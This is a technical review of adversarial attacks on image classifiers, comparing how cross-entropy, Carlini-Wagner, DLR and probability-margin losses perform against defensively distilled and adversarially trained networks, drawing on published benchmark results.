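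Carlini and Wagner measured this growth on MNIST in a short note from July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The $\ell_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 on a network without distillation and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$. The average grew by a factor of 83, close to the temperature, although the norm varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457.

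The measurements by Papernot and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, they found an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images after distillation at $T = 100$, compared with 8 images without distillation. They interpreted the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother. But they ran their networks in single precision, which cannot store numbers as small as $10^{-40}$ at full accuracy.

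### Why earlier attacks failed

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. For each pair of pixels, JSMA computes $\alpha$, the rate at which the pair raises the output for the target class, and $\beta$, the summed rate for all other classes. It picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ among those with positive $\alpha$ and negative $\beta$, sets both pixels to an extreme value, and repeats until the attack succeeds or 112 pixels have been changed. The success rate on MNIST fell as the distillation temperature rose, from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24.67% at $T = 5$, 6.78% at $T = 10$ and 0.45% at $T = 100$.

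JSMA can compute these rates from the softmax probabilities or from the logits. Papernot and colleagues used the probabilities when they attacked distilled networks, so the derivatives vanished and the attack had no basis for choosing pixels. Carlini and Wagner report that the logit version fails too. They attribute this to the attack treating all changes in the logits as equally important. It may reject a useful pixel because that pixel also raises the logit of a class with no realistic chance of being predicted. They argue that larger logits make this problem worse.

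That argument is incomplete. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100 for every pair of pixels, so the pairs keep the same ranking and JSMA chooses the same pixels. If the logit version does worse on a distilled network, distillation must also have changed how the logits respond to pixels relative to one another.

The July note repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which returns the probabilities to an ordinary size. Carlini and Wagner also replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$ and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. With these changes, the attack reached the chosen target class on 96.4% of images at $T = 100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images, changing 45 pixels on average. They acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely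 fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

The division by $T$ must account for almost all of the improvement. Probabilities sum to 1, so any gain for the target class is an equal loss for the other classes, and $\beta = -\alpha$. The old product is then $\alpha^2$ and the new difference is $2\alpha$, and both rank the pixels in the same order where $\alpha$ is positive.

Other attacks failed for the same numerical reason. The oldest of them, L-BFGS, uses the optimisation algorithm of the same name to minimise the distance to the original image plus a loss, commonly cross-entropy. On a distilled network, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and the search stops. Carlini and Wagner report that this can be fixed either by dividing the logits by $T$ or by replacing cross-entropy with an objective on the logits, such as the CW loss.

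*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, on MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The method's success rate fell from 88.03% without distillation to less than 1.5% at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner cite this result as evidence that the defence withstands the method even after division by $T$, and say they cannot explain why. However, Papernot and McDaniel's description of the experiment does not mention dividing by $T$. If they computed the gradient at temperature 1, it would have been zero for most images, and the step would have left those images unchanged.

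*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) claims that even attacks older and simpler than the CW attack get past defensive distillation, which it considers inherently unable to stop targeted attacks. The gradient formula for cross-entropy offers a possible reason. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class, and all the weights vanish when that class has a probability near 1. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class. When the true class has a probability near 1, the weight is then close to +1 on the target and −1 on the true class, however large the logits are. This gradient vanishes only if the software rounds the target's probability to zero before taking its logarithm. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this.

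### The seven objectives

In the August 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner looked for the best objective systematically. They wanted the smallest change $\delta$ for which the network chooses a target class $t$. They replaced this condition with a function $f$ that should be zero or negative exactly when the network chooses $t$, and minimised

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where the constant $c$ sets the weight of misclassification relative to distance. They compared seven candidates for $f$ on 1,000 MNIST instances. In the table, $[a]^+$ means the larger of $a$ and 0, and $\mathrm{softplus}(a) = \log(1 + e^a)$ is a smooth version of it. The distances are $\ell_2$ lengths averaged over successful attacks only. A random target is any wrong class, and the hardest target is the wrong class that requires the most effort.

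| Objective | Formula | Success, random target | Mean distance | Success, hardest target | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy for $t$, with a constant | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| $f_2$ | $[\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t]^+$ | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| $f_4$ | $[0.5 - p_t]^+$ | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
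| $f_5$ | a logarithm of $p_t$, with a constant | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| $f_6$ | $[\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t]^+$ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The short distances for $f_2$ and $f_3$ are misleading because these objectives failed on most images, presumably including the difficult ones. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, $f_6$ has the shortest distances, but they are only a few per cent shorter than those for $f_5$ and $f_7$. The table describes $f_1$ and $f_5$ in words because the paper's formulas for them appear to contain misprints. Minimising $f_1$ as printed would push the input away from the target, and $f_5$ as printed takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

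Carlini and Wagner prefer $f_6$ because one constant $c$ can serve for the whole search. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the decision boundary. An objective on the probability, such as $f_4$, therefore has a tiny gradient at the start. To outweigh the distance term there, $c$ must be larger than the inverse of that gradient, and for $f_4$ it averaged $10^6$. Near the boundary, the gradient is hundreds of thousands of times larger, so with the same $c$ the distance term has almost no effect and the attack produces an unnecessarily large change. The gradient of a logit difference, as in $f_6$, stays roughly the same along this line.

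This explanation fits $f_4$ better than cross-entropy ($f_1$), though Carlini and Wagner apply it to both. The gradient of $p_t$ is tiny when $p_t$ is tiny, but the gradient of $-\log p_t$ is not, as the targeted weights above show. This is consistent with their results, in which $f_1$ always succeeded and $f_4$ often failed. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

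The results for $f_7$ also complicate the case against cross-entropy ($f_1$). For the target class, cross-entropy is $\log(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{z_i - z_t})$. Keeping only the largest term of the sum and subtracting $\log 2$ gives exactly $f_7$. When one class dominates the sum, the two objectives therefore have practically the same gradient. Yet the attack needed an average distance of 3.53 with $f_7$ and 4.35 with $f_1$. The influence of the other classes or numerical details of the code might explain the difference. The comparison is thus strong evidence against objectives that are linear in the probabilities, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

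Removing the lower limit of zero from $f_6$ gives the CW loss for a targeted attack. An untargeted attack replaces the target class with the true class and maximises the expression instead of minimising it.

### The CW attack step by step

The $\ell_2$ version of the attack combines $f_6$ with a device that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Instead of changing the pixels directly, it searches over a new variable $w$ and computes each pixel value as

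$$x'_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_j) + 1\right)$$

The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid image. A value of $w_j = 0$ corresponds to a pixel value of 0.5, and $w_j = 3$ to about 0.998. The attack then solves

$$\min_w \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where the network computes the logits from $x'$.

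Carlini and Wagner also tried two simpler ways to keep pixel values in the valid range. Projection cuts the values back to the range after each step, which can disturb optimisers that carry momentum between steps. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck outside the range, where its gradient is zero. The choice made little difference to $f_6$ in their tests, where the mean distance for random targets was 3.47 with the new variable, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping.

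For a given $c$, the attack minimises the objective with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. It uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, raising $c$ to give misclassification more weight when it finds no adversarial example, and lowering $c$ to look for a closer one when it does. On MNIST, values of $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but led to larger changes. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

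The comparison of objectives used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 gradient steps per image and target. Most of these steps were unnecessary, because Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps of each round. The attack can also start from several random points near the original image to avoid poor local minima. At the end, it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. If the rounding undoes the misclassification, a greedy search restores it by changing one pixel at a time.

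The parameter $\kappa$ controls how confidently the network misclassifies the adversarial example. With $\kappa = 0$, the margin term stops falling when the target's logit equals the highest other logit, leaving only the distance term to minimize. With $\kappa = 20$, the margin term keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20. Probabilities would be a poor scale for the margin because they barely distinguish a lead of 20 from a lead of 40.

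Two other versions of the attack use the $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. For $\ell_0$, which counts changed pixels, the attack runs the $\ell_2$ version repeatedly and each time freezes the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification. For $\ell_\infty$, the attack penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$, and multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 whenever all changes are below it. Adding the $\ell_\infty$ norm itself to the objective works badly, because only the pixel with the largest change affects the norm, and the search oscillates between pixels.

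### Results with and without distillation

Carlini and Wagner tested all three versions on undefended networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at $T = 100$. Every version succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean size of the change for random targets. These distances are not comparable with those in the table of objectives, where the same objective produced about twice the $\ell_2$ distance on MNIST.

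| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled | ImageNet, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 410 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

An attack here succeeds if it reaches the target class with a change of any size, so a 100% success rate does not imply zero robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. The MNIST distances support this, but on CIFAR-10 the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances rose by about 80%. The average $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.023 is still below the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

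Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA's success rate dropped rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the mean distance to the adversarial examples found by the $\ell_2$ CW attack hardly depended on temperature (correlation −0.05). If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, this distance should have grown.

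A second test needed no gradients from the distilled network. It relied on transfer, since an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Carlini and Wagner made examples on an undefended MNIST network with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40 and tested them on other networks. Between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. On a distilled network, it reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it, which independently confirms that the distilled network still had adversarial examples.

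### How much the loss matters on undefended networks

The August paper also compares the CW attack with iterative gradient sign, a forerunner of PGD that takes repeated sign steps on a loss such as cross-entropy. On the undefended networks, iterative gradient sign reached random targets on 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 99% of ImageNet images. Its mean $\ell_\infty$ distances were 0.19, 0.014 and 0.01, compared with 0.16, 0.013 and 0.006 for the CW attack. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, it found slightly smaller changes than the CW attack (0.0078 against 0.0092). The single-step fast gradient sign method reached random targets on only 42%, 51% and 2% of images, so taking many steps mattered far more than switching to the logit margin.

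Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on an undefended ImageNet network, where cross-entropy and the CW loss both caused errors on every image. When both losses cause errors on every image within the budget, robust accuracy can't distinguish them. The attacks may still differ in how small a change they need and how many steps they take to find it.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured both for 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark tested the attacks on one undefended and four defended networks for CIFAR-10, and on one undefended and three adversarially trained networks for ImageNet. For every image, it records the size of the smallest successful change that any attack found. On each network, an attack scores 100% if it always matches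 this size and 0% if it finds no successful change within the relevant range. Its final score is the average over the networks.

Most of the leading attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images when the size of the change was unlimited, so the ranking depended mainly on how small a change each attack found. On CIFAR-10, the five best $\ell_2$ attacks scored between 90.8% and 92.9%. Cinà and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to normalising the gradient, so that its size does not set the step length, and to varying the step size. Nearly all leading attacks do the first, and all the top-ranked attacks do the second. Normalising the gradient also weakens the original argument for $f_6$. Carlini and Wagner needed an objective whose gradient stayed in proportion to a distance term, but an attack with sign steps and a fixed budget has no distance term.

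The CW attack itself did poorly under these limits. Its $\ell_\infty$ implementations were among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 86.2% and a score of 62.5%. This result is weak evidence about the CW loss, because most CW implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of $c$ by default, and the benchmark had to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. Cinà and colleagues also found an implementation that computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one.

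One comparison in the benchmark does involve the loss, because the original implementation of APGD used cross-entropy, while the version in the AdvLib library uses DLR by default. The two scored about the same on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the AdvLib version scored 95.9% for $\ell_2$ and 97% for $\ell_\infty$, while the original scored only 36.2% and 39.1%. The implementations may differ in other ways too, so the loss may not explain the whole gap of almost 60 points. The undefended network contributes a quarter of the average and can account for at most 25 points, so more than half of the gap must come from the three adversarially trained networks.

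## Adversarially trained networks: small and mixed differences

Defensive distillation made the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and attacking the logits avoided this problem. Adversarial training usually leaves the gradient usable, so the cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses differ mainly in how they weight the classes. On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, switching between them rarely changes measured robust accuracy by more than two percentage points, and no loss is best on every network.

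### An early comparison

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their own networks with both cross-entropy and the CW loss. Their CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps on cross-entropy and 46.8% against 30 steps on the CW loss. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy after 40 steps was 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the CW loss. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on both datasets, even with fewer steps on CIFAR-10. They had trained both networks on PGD with cross-entropy, so if the networks had adapted to that particular attack, one would expect the CW loss to be stronger.

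On MNIST, the CW loss with a confidence parameter $\kappa$ of 50 gave a robust accuracy of 93.9%. The parameter could hardly matter here, since it only determines how far the attack continues after the network has made an error. A longer search had a much larger effect, with PGD on cross-entropy lowering the robust accuracy to 89.3% when run for 100 steps from 20 random starts.

The losses differed much more when Mądry and colleagues made the adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network and then tested them on the original. The original network's accuracy was 64.2% after seven steps on cross-entropy and 78.7% after 30 steps on the CW loss. A likely reason is that an attack using the CW loss without a high $\kappa$ stops just past the copy's decision boundary, which differs slightly from the original network's. The MNIST results fit this explanation. Accuracy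 on transferred examples was 97.0% with the plain CW loss, 96.4% with $\kappa = 50$ and 96.0% with cross-entropy.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one network per dataset, and the attacks used fixed step sizes.

### The comparison on 43 networks

Croce and Hein made a much larger comparison in 2020. They took 43 deterministic networks from recent papers, all trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks: 31 for CIFAR-10, two for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), nine for MNIST and one for ImageNet. They attacked each network using cross-entropy, the CW loss and the untargeted DLR loss. With each loss, they ran APGD, as well as plain PGD and PGD with momentum, each at step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. They used the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

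| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size $\epsilon/4$ | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The table gives the average robust accuracy over all 43 networks. The first row shows the PGD setting that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. APGD did better than the best of the six PGD versions on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with DLR.

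On average, cross-entropy is clearly the worst loss and DLR the best, but a few unusual networks produce most of these differences. Three networks account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the CW loss. On these three, robust accuracy is 24, 39 and 85 points higher under APGD with cross-entropy than with the CW loss. DLR's lead over the CW loss comes from five other networks. On the remaining 38, robust accuracy averages about 48.4% with the CW loss and about 49.0% with DLR.

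Counting networks instead of averaging points also changes the ranking. With APGD, the CW loss gives a lower robust accuracy than DLR on 31 of the 43 networks and a higher one on eight. On the other four, the two results are within one point. Croce and Hein describe DLR as comparable to the CW loss but with less severe failures. This claim concerns the worst cases and is compatible with the CW loss being slightly stronger on most networks.

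### Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks

The count below covers ordinary networks, taken here to be the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031 and for which AutoAttack came within ten points of the robust accuracy in the original paper. Leaving out one further network, whose cross-entropy gradient is almost entirely zero, gives seventeen. This selection probably favours cross-entropy, because many of the original papers relied on PGD with that loss, and a network that defeats it would show a large discrepancy and be excluded. The comparison between the CW loss and DLR should be less affected.

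On these 17 networks, the average robust accuracy under APGD is about 49.5% with cross-entropy, 49.3% with the CW loss and 49.8% with DLR. These averages differ by at most half a point, compared with several points in the full set. The CW loss gives lower robust accuracy than DLR on all 17 networks, by half a point on average and about one point at most. It is stronger than cross-entropy on nine networks, weaker on seven and tied to the first decimal on one. Cross-entropy is stronger than DLR on ten.

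The next table shows seven of these networks, each of which Croce and Hein identify by the paper that introduced it. The papers are by Carmon, Alayrac, Rice, Qin, Engstrom, Ding and Mądry, each with colleagues. The last column gives the AutoAttack result.

| Network | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.47% | 60.48% | 60.64% | 59.53% |
| Alayrac | 59.86% | 61.13% | 62.03% | 56.03% |
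| Rice | 56.76% | 55.07% | 55.72% | 53.42% |
| Qin | 55.45% | 54.99% | 55.46% | 52.84% |
| Engstrom | 51.52% | 51.94% | 52.65% | 49.25% |
| Ding | 49.36% | 50.25% | 50.26% | 41.44% |
| Mądry | 44.56% | about 45.6% | 46.03% | 44.04% |

Cross-entropy is the strongest of the three losses on the Mądry network, where it leads the CW loss by about one point, as in the original paper. The type of training doesn't predict the order in any obvious way. Cross-entropy is the weakest loss on the Carmon network and the strongest on the Alayrac network, although both were trained with additional data.

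The consistent advantage of the CW loss over DLR fits the gradient formulas. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change sign steps, so DLR gains nothing from its scale invariance on a network with usable gradients. Part of each DLR step still goes toward lowering the third-largest logit. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, but the CW loss's advantage on all 17 networks is unlikely to be chance, even though it is only 0.01 points on the Ding network.

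Other choices in the attack have effects of similar size. On the Mądry network, the three losses differ by about 1.5 points, while changing the step size of plain PGD on cross-entropy from $\epsilon/4$ to $2\epsilon$ changes the result by 1.6 points, from 44.83% to 46.46%. On the Carmon network, the CW loss and DLR differ by 0.16 points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images. Restarts make a larger difference of 0.27 points there, as APGD on cross-entropy gives 61.74% without restarts and 61.47% with five. Comparing losses at different step sizes or with different numbers of restarts can therefore easily give the wrong ranking.

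All three losses also miss many errors. On each of the 17 networks, the best of the three gives a robust accuracy at least 0.5 points above AutoAttack's. The difference is 3.8 points on the Alayrac network and 7.9 on the Ding network. Most of this difference comes from attacks that target individual wrong classes. An evaluator can therefore overestimate a network's robustness considerably even when all three losses closely agree.

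### MNIST networks and $\ell_2$ attacks

Cross-entropy fails badly on two of the nine MNIST networks. On the other seven, the three losses are within 0.9 points of one another under APGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds more errors than the best of the three losses on eight of the nine networks, by up to about four points. On the ninth, it reduces robust accuracy to zero, as the CW and DLR losses also do. Square Attack's advantage suggests gradient masking, which changing the loss does not remove here.

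For $\ell_2$ attacks, Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.5 and one ImageNet network with a budget of 3. They call the differences between the losses marginal. With APGD, cross-entropy gives the lowest robust accuracy on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, but the accuracies under the three losses differ by at most 0.6 points on each network. On the ImageNet network, robust accuracy is 31.5% with cross-entropy, 30.7% with the CW loss and 30.9% with DLR, a difference of at most eight images out of 1,000.

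### The probability-margin loss

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compare the three losses on newer networks and propose another, the probability-margin (PM) loss. It replaces the logits in the CW loss with probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM}(z, y) = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y$$

The PM loss lies between −1 and 1 and, like the CW loss, is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. In the earlier ten-class example, it equals −0.01 at point A and +0.02 at point B, so it correctly ranks B, the misclassified point, higher. The spread of probability at point A brings the loss close to zero, but spreading alone can't make it positive.

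Xie and colleagues' case against logit margins is that these ignore most of the classes. The CW loss always pushes towards the current runner-up, and DLR adds only the third class. Cross-entropy does consider every class, but they argue that it has difficulty concentrating on one of them. They want a loss that explores several classes and then commits to one, and they show that the gradient of the PM loss combines two familiar gradients. With $m$ for the runner-up,

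$$\nabla_x \mathrm{PM} = p_y \, \nabla_x (-\log p_y) + p_m \, \nabla_x \log p_m$$

The first term is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the probability of the true class. The second is the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy attack, which raises the probability of the runner-up. With equal weights, the two terms would sum to the gradient of the CW loss, because $\log p_m - \log p_y = z_m - z_y$. The new loss therefore differs from the CW loss only in weighting the two terms by the current probabilities.

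The corresponding weights on the logits are

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{PM}}{\partial z_y} = -p_y(1 - p_y + p_m), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{PM}}{\partial z_m} = p_m(1 + p_y - p_m), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{PM}}{\partial z_i} = p_i(p_y - p_m)$$

where $i$ is any other class. While the true class has a clear lead, the attack also raises these other classes, as it would with cross-entropy. Their weights shrink as the runner-up catches up, and at the decision boundary they are zero, so the direction is then the same as for the CW loss. For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier worked example, the weights are −0.220, 0.204, 0.012 and 0.004. This vector is about 3 degrees from the one for the CW loss, compared with 7 degrees for cross-entropy.

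Carlini and Wagner had already used the PM loss's difference of probabilities for targeted attacks, in their objective $f_2$. It performed badly, partly because its gradient did not stay in balance with the distance term. PGD has no distance term, so it avoids this problem.

Numerical underflow remains a problem. If all logits in the worked example are ten times as large, the weight on the true class is only about $-4 \times 10^{-9}$, and if they are 100 times as large, all the weights round to zero in single precision. The PM loss therefore lacks the main protection that logit margins offer. It suits networks with moderate logits, and an evaluator who doesn't know the size of the logits should not rely on it alone.

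### Results on newer networks

Xie and colleagues tested the losses on 29 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness: the top ten for CIFAR-10, the top eight for CIFAR-100 and the top eleven for ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255 for the first two datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and each untargeted attack ran for 100 steps. They tested the three usual losses, their own loss and MIFPE, which Yu and Xu designed in 2023 to reduce the effect of rounding errors on the gradient.

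The table gives averages calculated from their results for individual networks. All columns except the last refer to APGD with the loss named.

| Networks | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | PM | MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (8) | 41.1% | 38.2% | 38.3% | 37.6% | 37.2% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet (11) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 53.5% |

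The CW loss again has a small but regular advantage over DLR. It gives the lower figure on 24 networks, the higher figure on four, and the same figure on one. One of DLR's four wins may be a misprint, because the figure matches the one for cross-entropy and is a full point below DLR's result with plain PGD. No other DLR result differs this much between PGD and APGD.

Cross-entropy does worse on the small-image datasets than it did on the 17 older networks. It is the weakest of the three usual losses on all 18 CIFAR networks, and trails the CW loss by an average of 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap comes from one network that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, where cross-entropy gives 74.59% and the CW loss 69.28%. Without that network, the average gap is 1.6 points. The networks in the two comparisons differ in size, training data and training method,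 so the results don't show why cross-entropy does worse here.

On ImageNet, a similar hybrid network accounts for almost the entire gap, with a robust accuracy of 67.24% for cross-entropy and 59.56% for the CW loss. On the other ten adversarially trained networks, the averages are 55.3% for cross-entropy, 55.2% for the CW loss and 55.6% for DLR. AttackBench found a gap of almost 60 points between two ImageNet implementations of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR. It did not measure robust accuracy, but since the two losses perform so similarly on these ten networks, its gap probably comes mostly from other differences between the implementations.

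The PM loss gives a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the CW loss and DLR on all 29 networks, with both plain PGD and APGD. Its advantage over the CW loss averages 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet. Changing the balance between its two terms made little difference. When Xie and colleagues multiplied the runner-up's probability by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 in PGD attacks on six networks, the results for each network varied by at most 0.6 points.

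MIFPE is usually stronger than the PM loss in these experiments, giving a lower figure on 27 of the 29 networks with APGD and on 28 with plain PGD. The exceptions are hybrid networks, where MIFPE can do much worse. On the ImageNet hybrid with APGD, it gives 62.36%, against 59.18% for the PM loss. The success of the PM loss therefore shows that an attack can improve on the plain logit margin, but not that using probabilities is the best way to do so. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found that unscaled logits did best among seven ways of scaling the margin.

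Here too, how the attack takes its steps matters about as much as the loss. On six of these networks, Xie and colleagues replaced PGD's sign steps with the Adam optimiser. This weakened the attacks, raising robust accuracy by about 0.6 to 2.1 points depending on the network and the loss. The PM loss remained the strongest of the four losses on all six networks, followed by the CW loss.

### Does cross-entropy get worse with more classes?

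A common explanation for the weakness of cross-entropy is that it rises when the true class loses probability to any other classes, even if none overtakes it. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives a version of this argument for attacks on a system that combines the predictions of several participants. It argues for the CW loss because that loss concentrates on the two most likely classes, while cross-entropy acts on all of them. The paper is wrong to say that cross-entropy penalises all classes equally, since it weights each wrong class by its probability. With more classes, the true class can lose probability to more of them, so the gap between cross-entropy and the CW loss should widen.

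Cross-entropy usually trails the CW loss by more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has 10. Xie and colleagues' list contains five pairs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks in which both networks come from the same paper and have the same architecture. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100 in four of these pairs (in one, 4.3 points instead of 1.9) and slightly smaller in the fifth (1.2 points instead of 1.3). Croce and Hein's networks include one more such pair, from a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which the gap rises from 0.8 to about 2.4 points. Between the two networks by Rice and colleagues, the gap falls from 1.7 to about 0.4 points, but these networks also differ in architecture.

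The ImageNet results, with 1,000 classes, contradict the explanation. Without the hybrid, cross-entropy and the CW loss are almost equally strong on the ImageNet networks, and cross-entropy is stronger on six of the ten. Cross-entropy is also the strongest loss on the one ImageNet network in Croce and Hein's $\ell_\infty$ comparison, where it leaves 30.9% robust accuracy compared with 32.0% for DLR. The number of classes is not the only difference, because ImageNet attacks use half the usual CIFAR budget and larger images, and many of the newer networks have a different architecture. Still, a strong effect of the class count should have produced a visible gap.

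Gao and colleagues ran another test with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so here higher figures mean a stronger attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | CW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.27% | 49.13% | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 10 | 41.89% | 45.08% | 3.19 |
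| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.60% | 74.55% | 0.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 78.78% | 81.19% | 2.41 |

The largest difference occurs on a dataset with only ten classes, and the differences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are almost the same. The dataset evidently affects the size of the difference, but the number of classes doesn't explain how.

The gap can change with the images, even for the same network and classes. Xie and colleagues also attacked five of the ImageNet networks on CC1M, a set of one million captioned web images. These images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeds if it changes the network's original prediction. On the four networks that are not hybrids, PGD with cross-entropy trails PGD with the CW loss by an average of 0.2 points on the ordinary ImageNet test images and 2.2 points on CC1M. For one of these networks, the gap grows from 1.0 to 5.3 points. All four networks distinguish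 1,000 classes in both tests, so the images must cause the change. Perhaps the web images often match no class well, which leaves several wrong classes with similar probabilities, but Xie and colleagues did not measure this.

Having more classes may also make the CW loss less effective. It targets whichever wrong class is currently the runner-up, and Gao and colleagues point out that another class might lead to an adversarial example more easily. With 1,000 classes, there are more alternatives that could be easier targets. This could offset cross-entropy's problem with spreading probability, and so explain why the two losses are level on ImageNet. Results for the PM loss are consistent with this explanation. It gives some weight to all the other classes early in the attack and then concentrates on the runner-up, and its advantage over the CW loss is largest on ImageNet.

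## A network with very large logits

Three networks account for most of the gap between cross-entropy and the CW loss in Croce and Hein's comparison of 43 networks. Croce and Hein look more closely at one of them, a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Its logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero on most images. This shows that cross-entropy can fail because of scale, and Croce and Hein use it to argue for a scale-invariant loss. However, the CW loss is not scale-invariant, and it is stronger on this network than both cross-entropy and the DLR loss.

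### The rescaling test

The network classifies 81.30% of the unchanged test images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked it on 1,000 test images, using 100 steps of $\ell_\infty$ PGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031. They ran the attack with the original logits and with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Each time, they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero on correctly classified images.

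With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. This doesn't change any of the network's decisions, so it cannot make the network easier to fool. The high robust accuracy at the original scale was therefore due to the attack failing.

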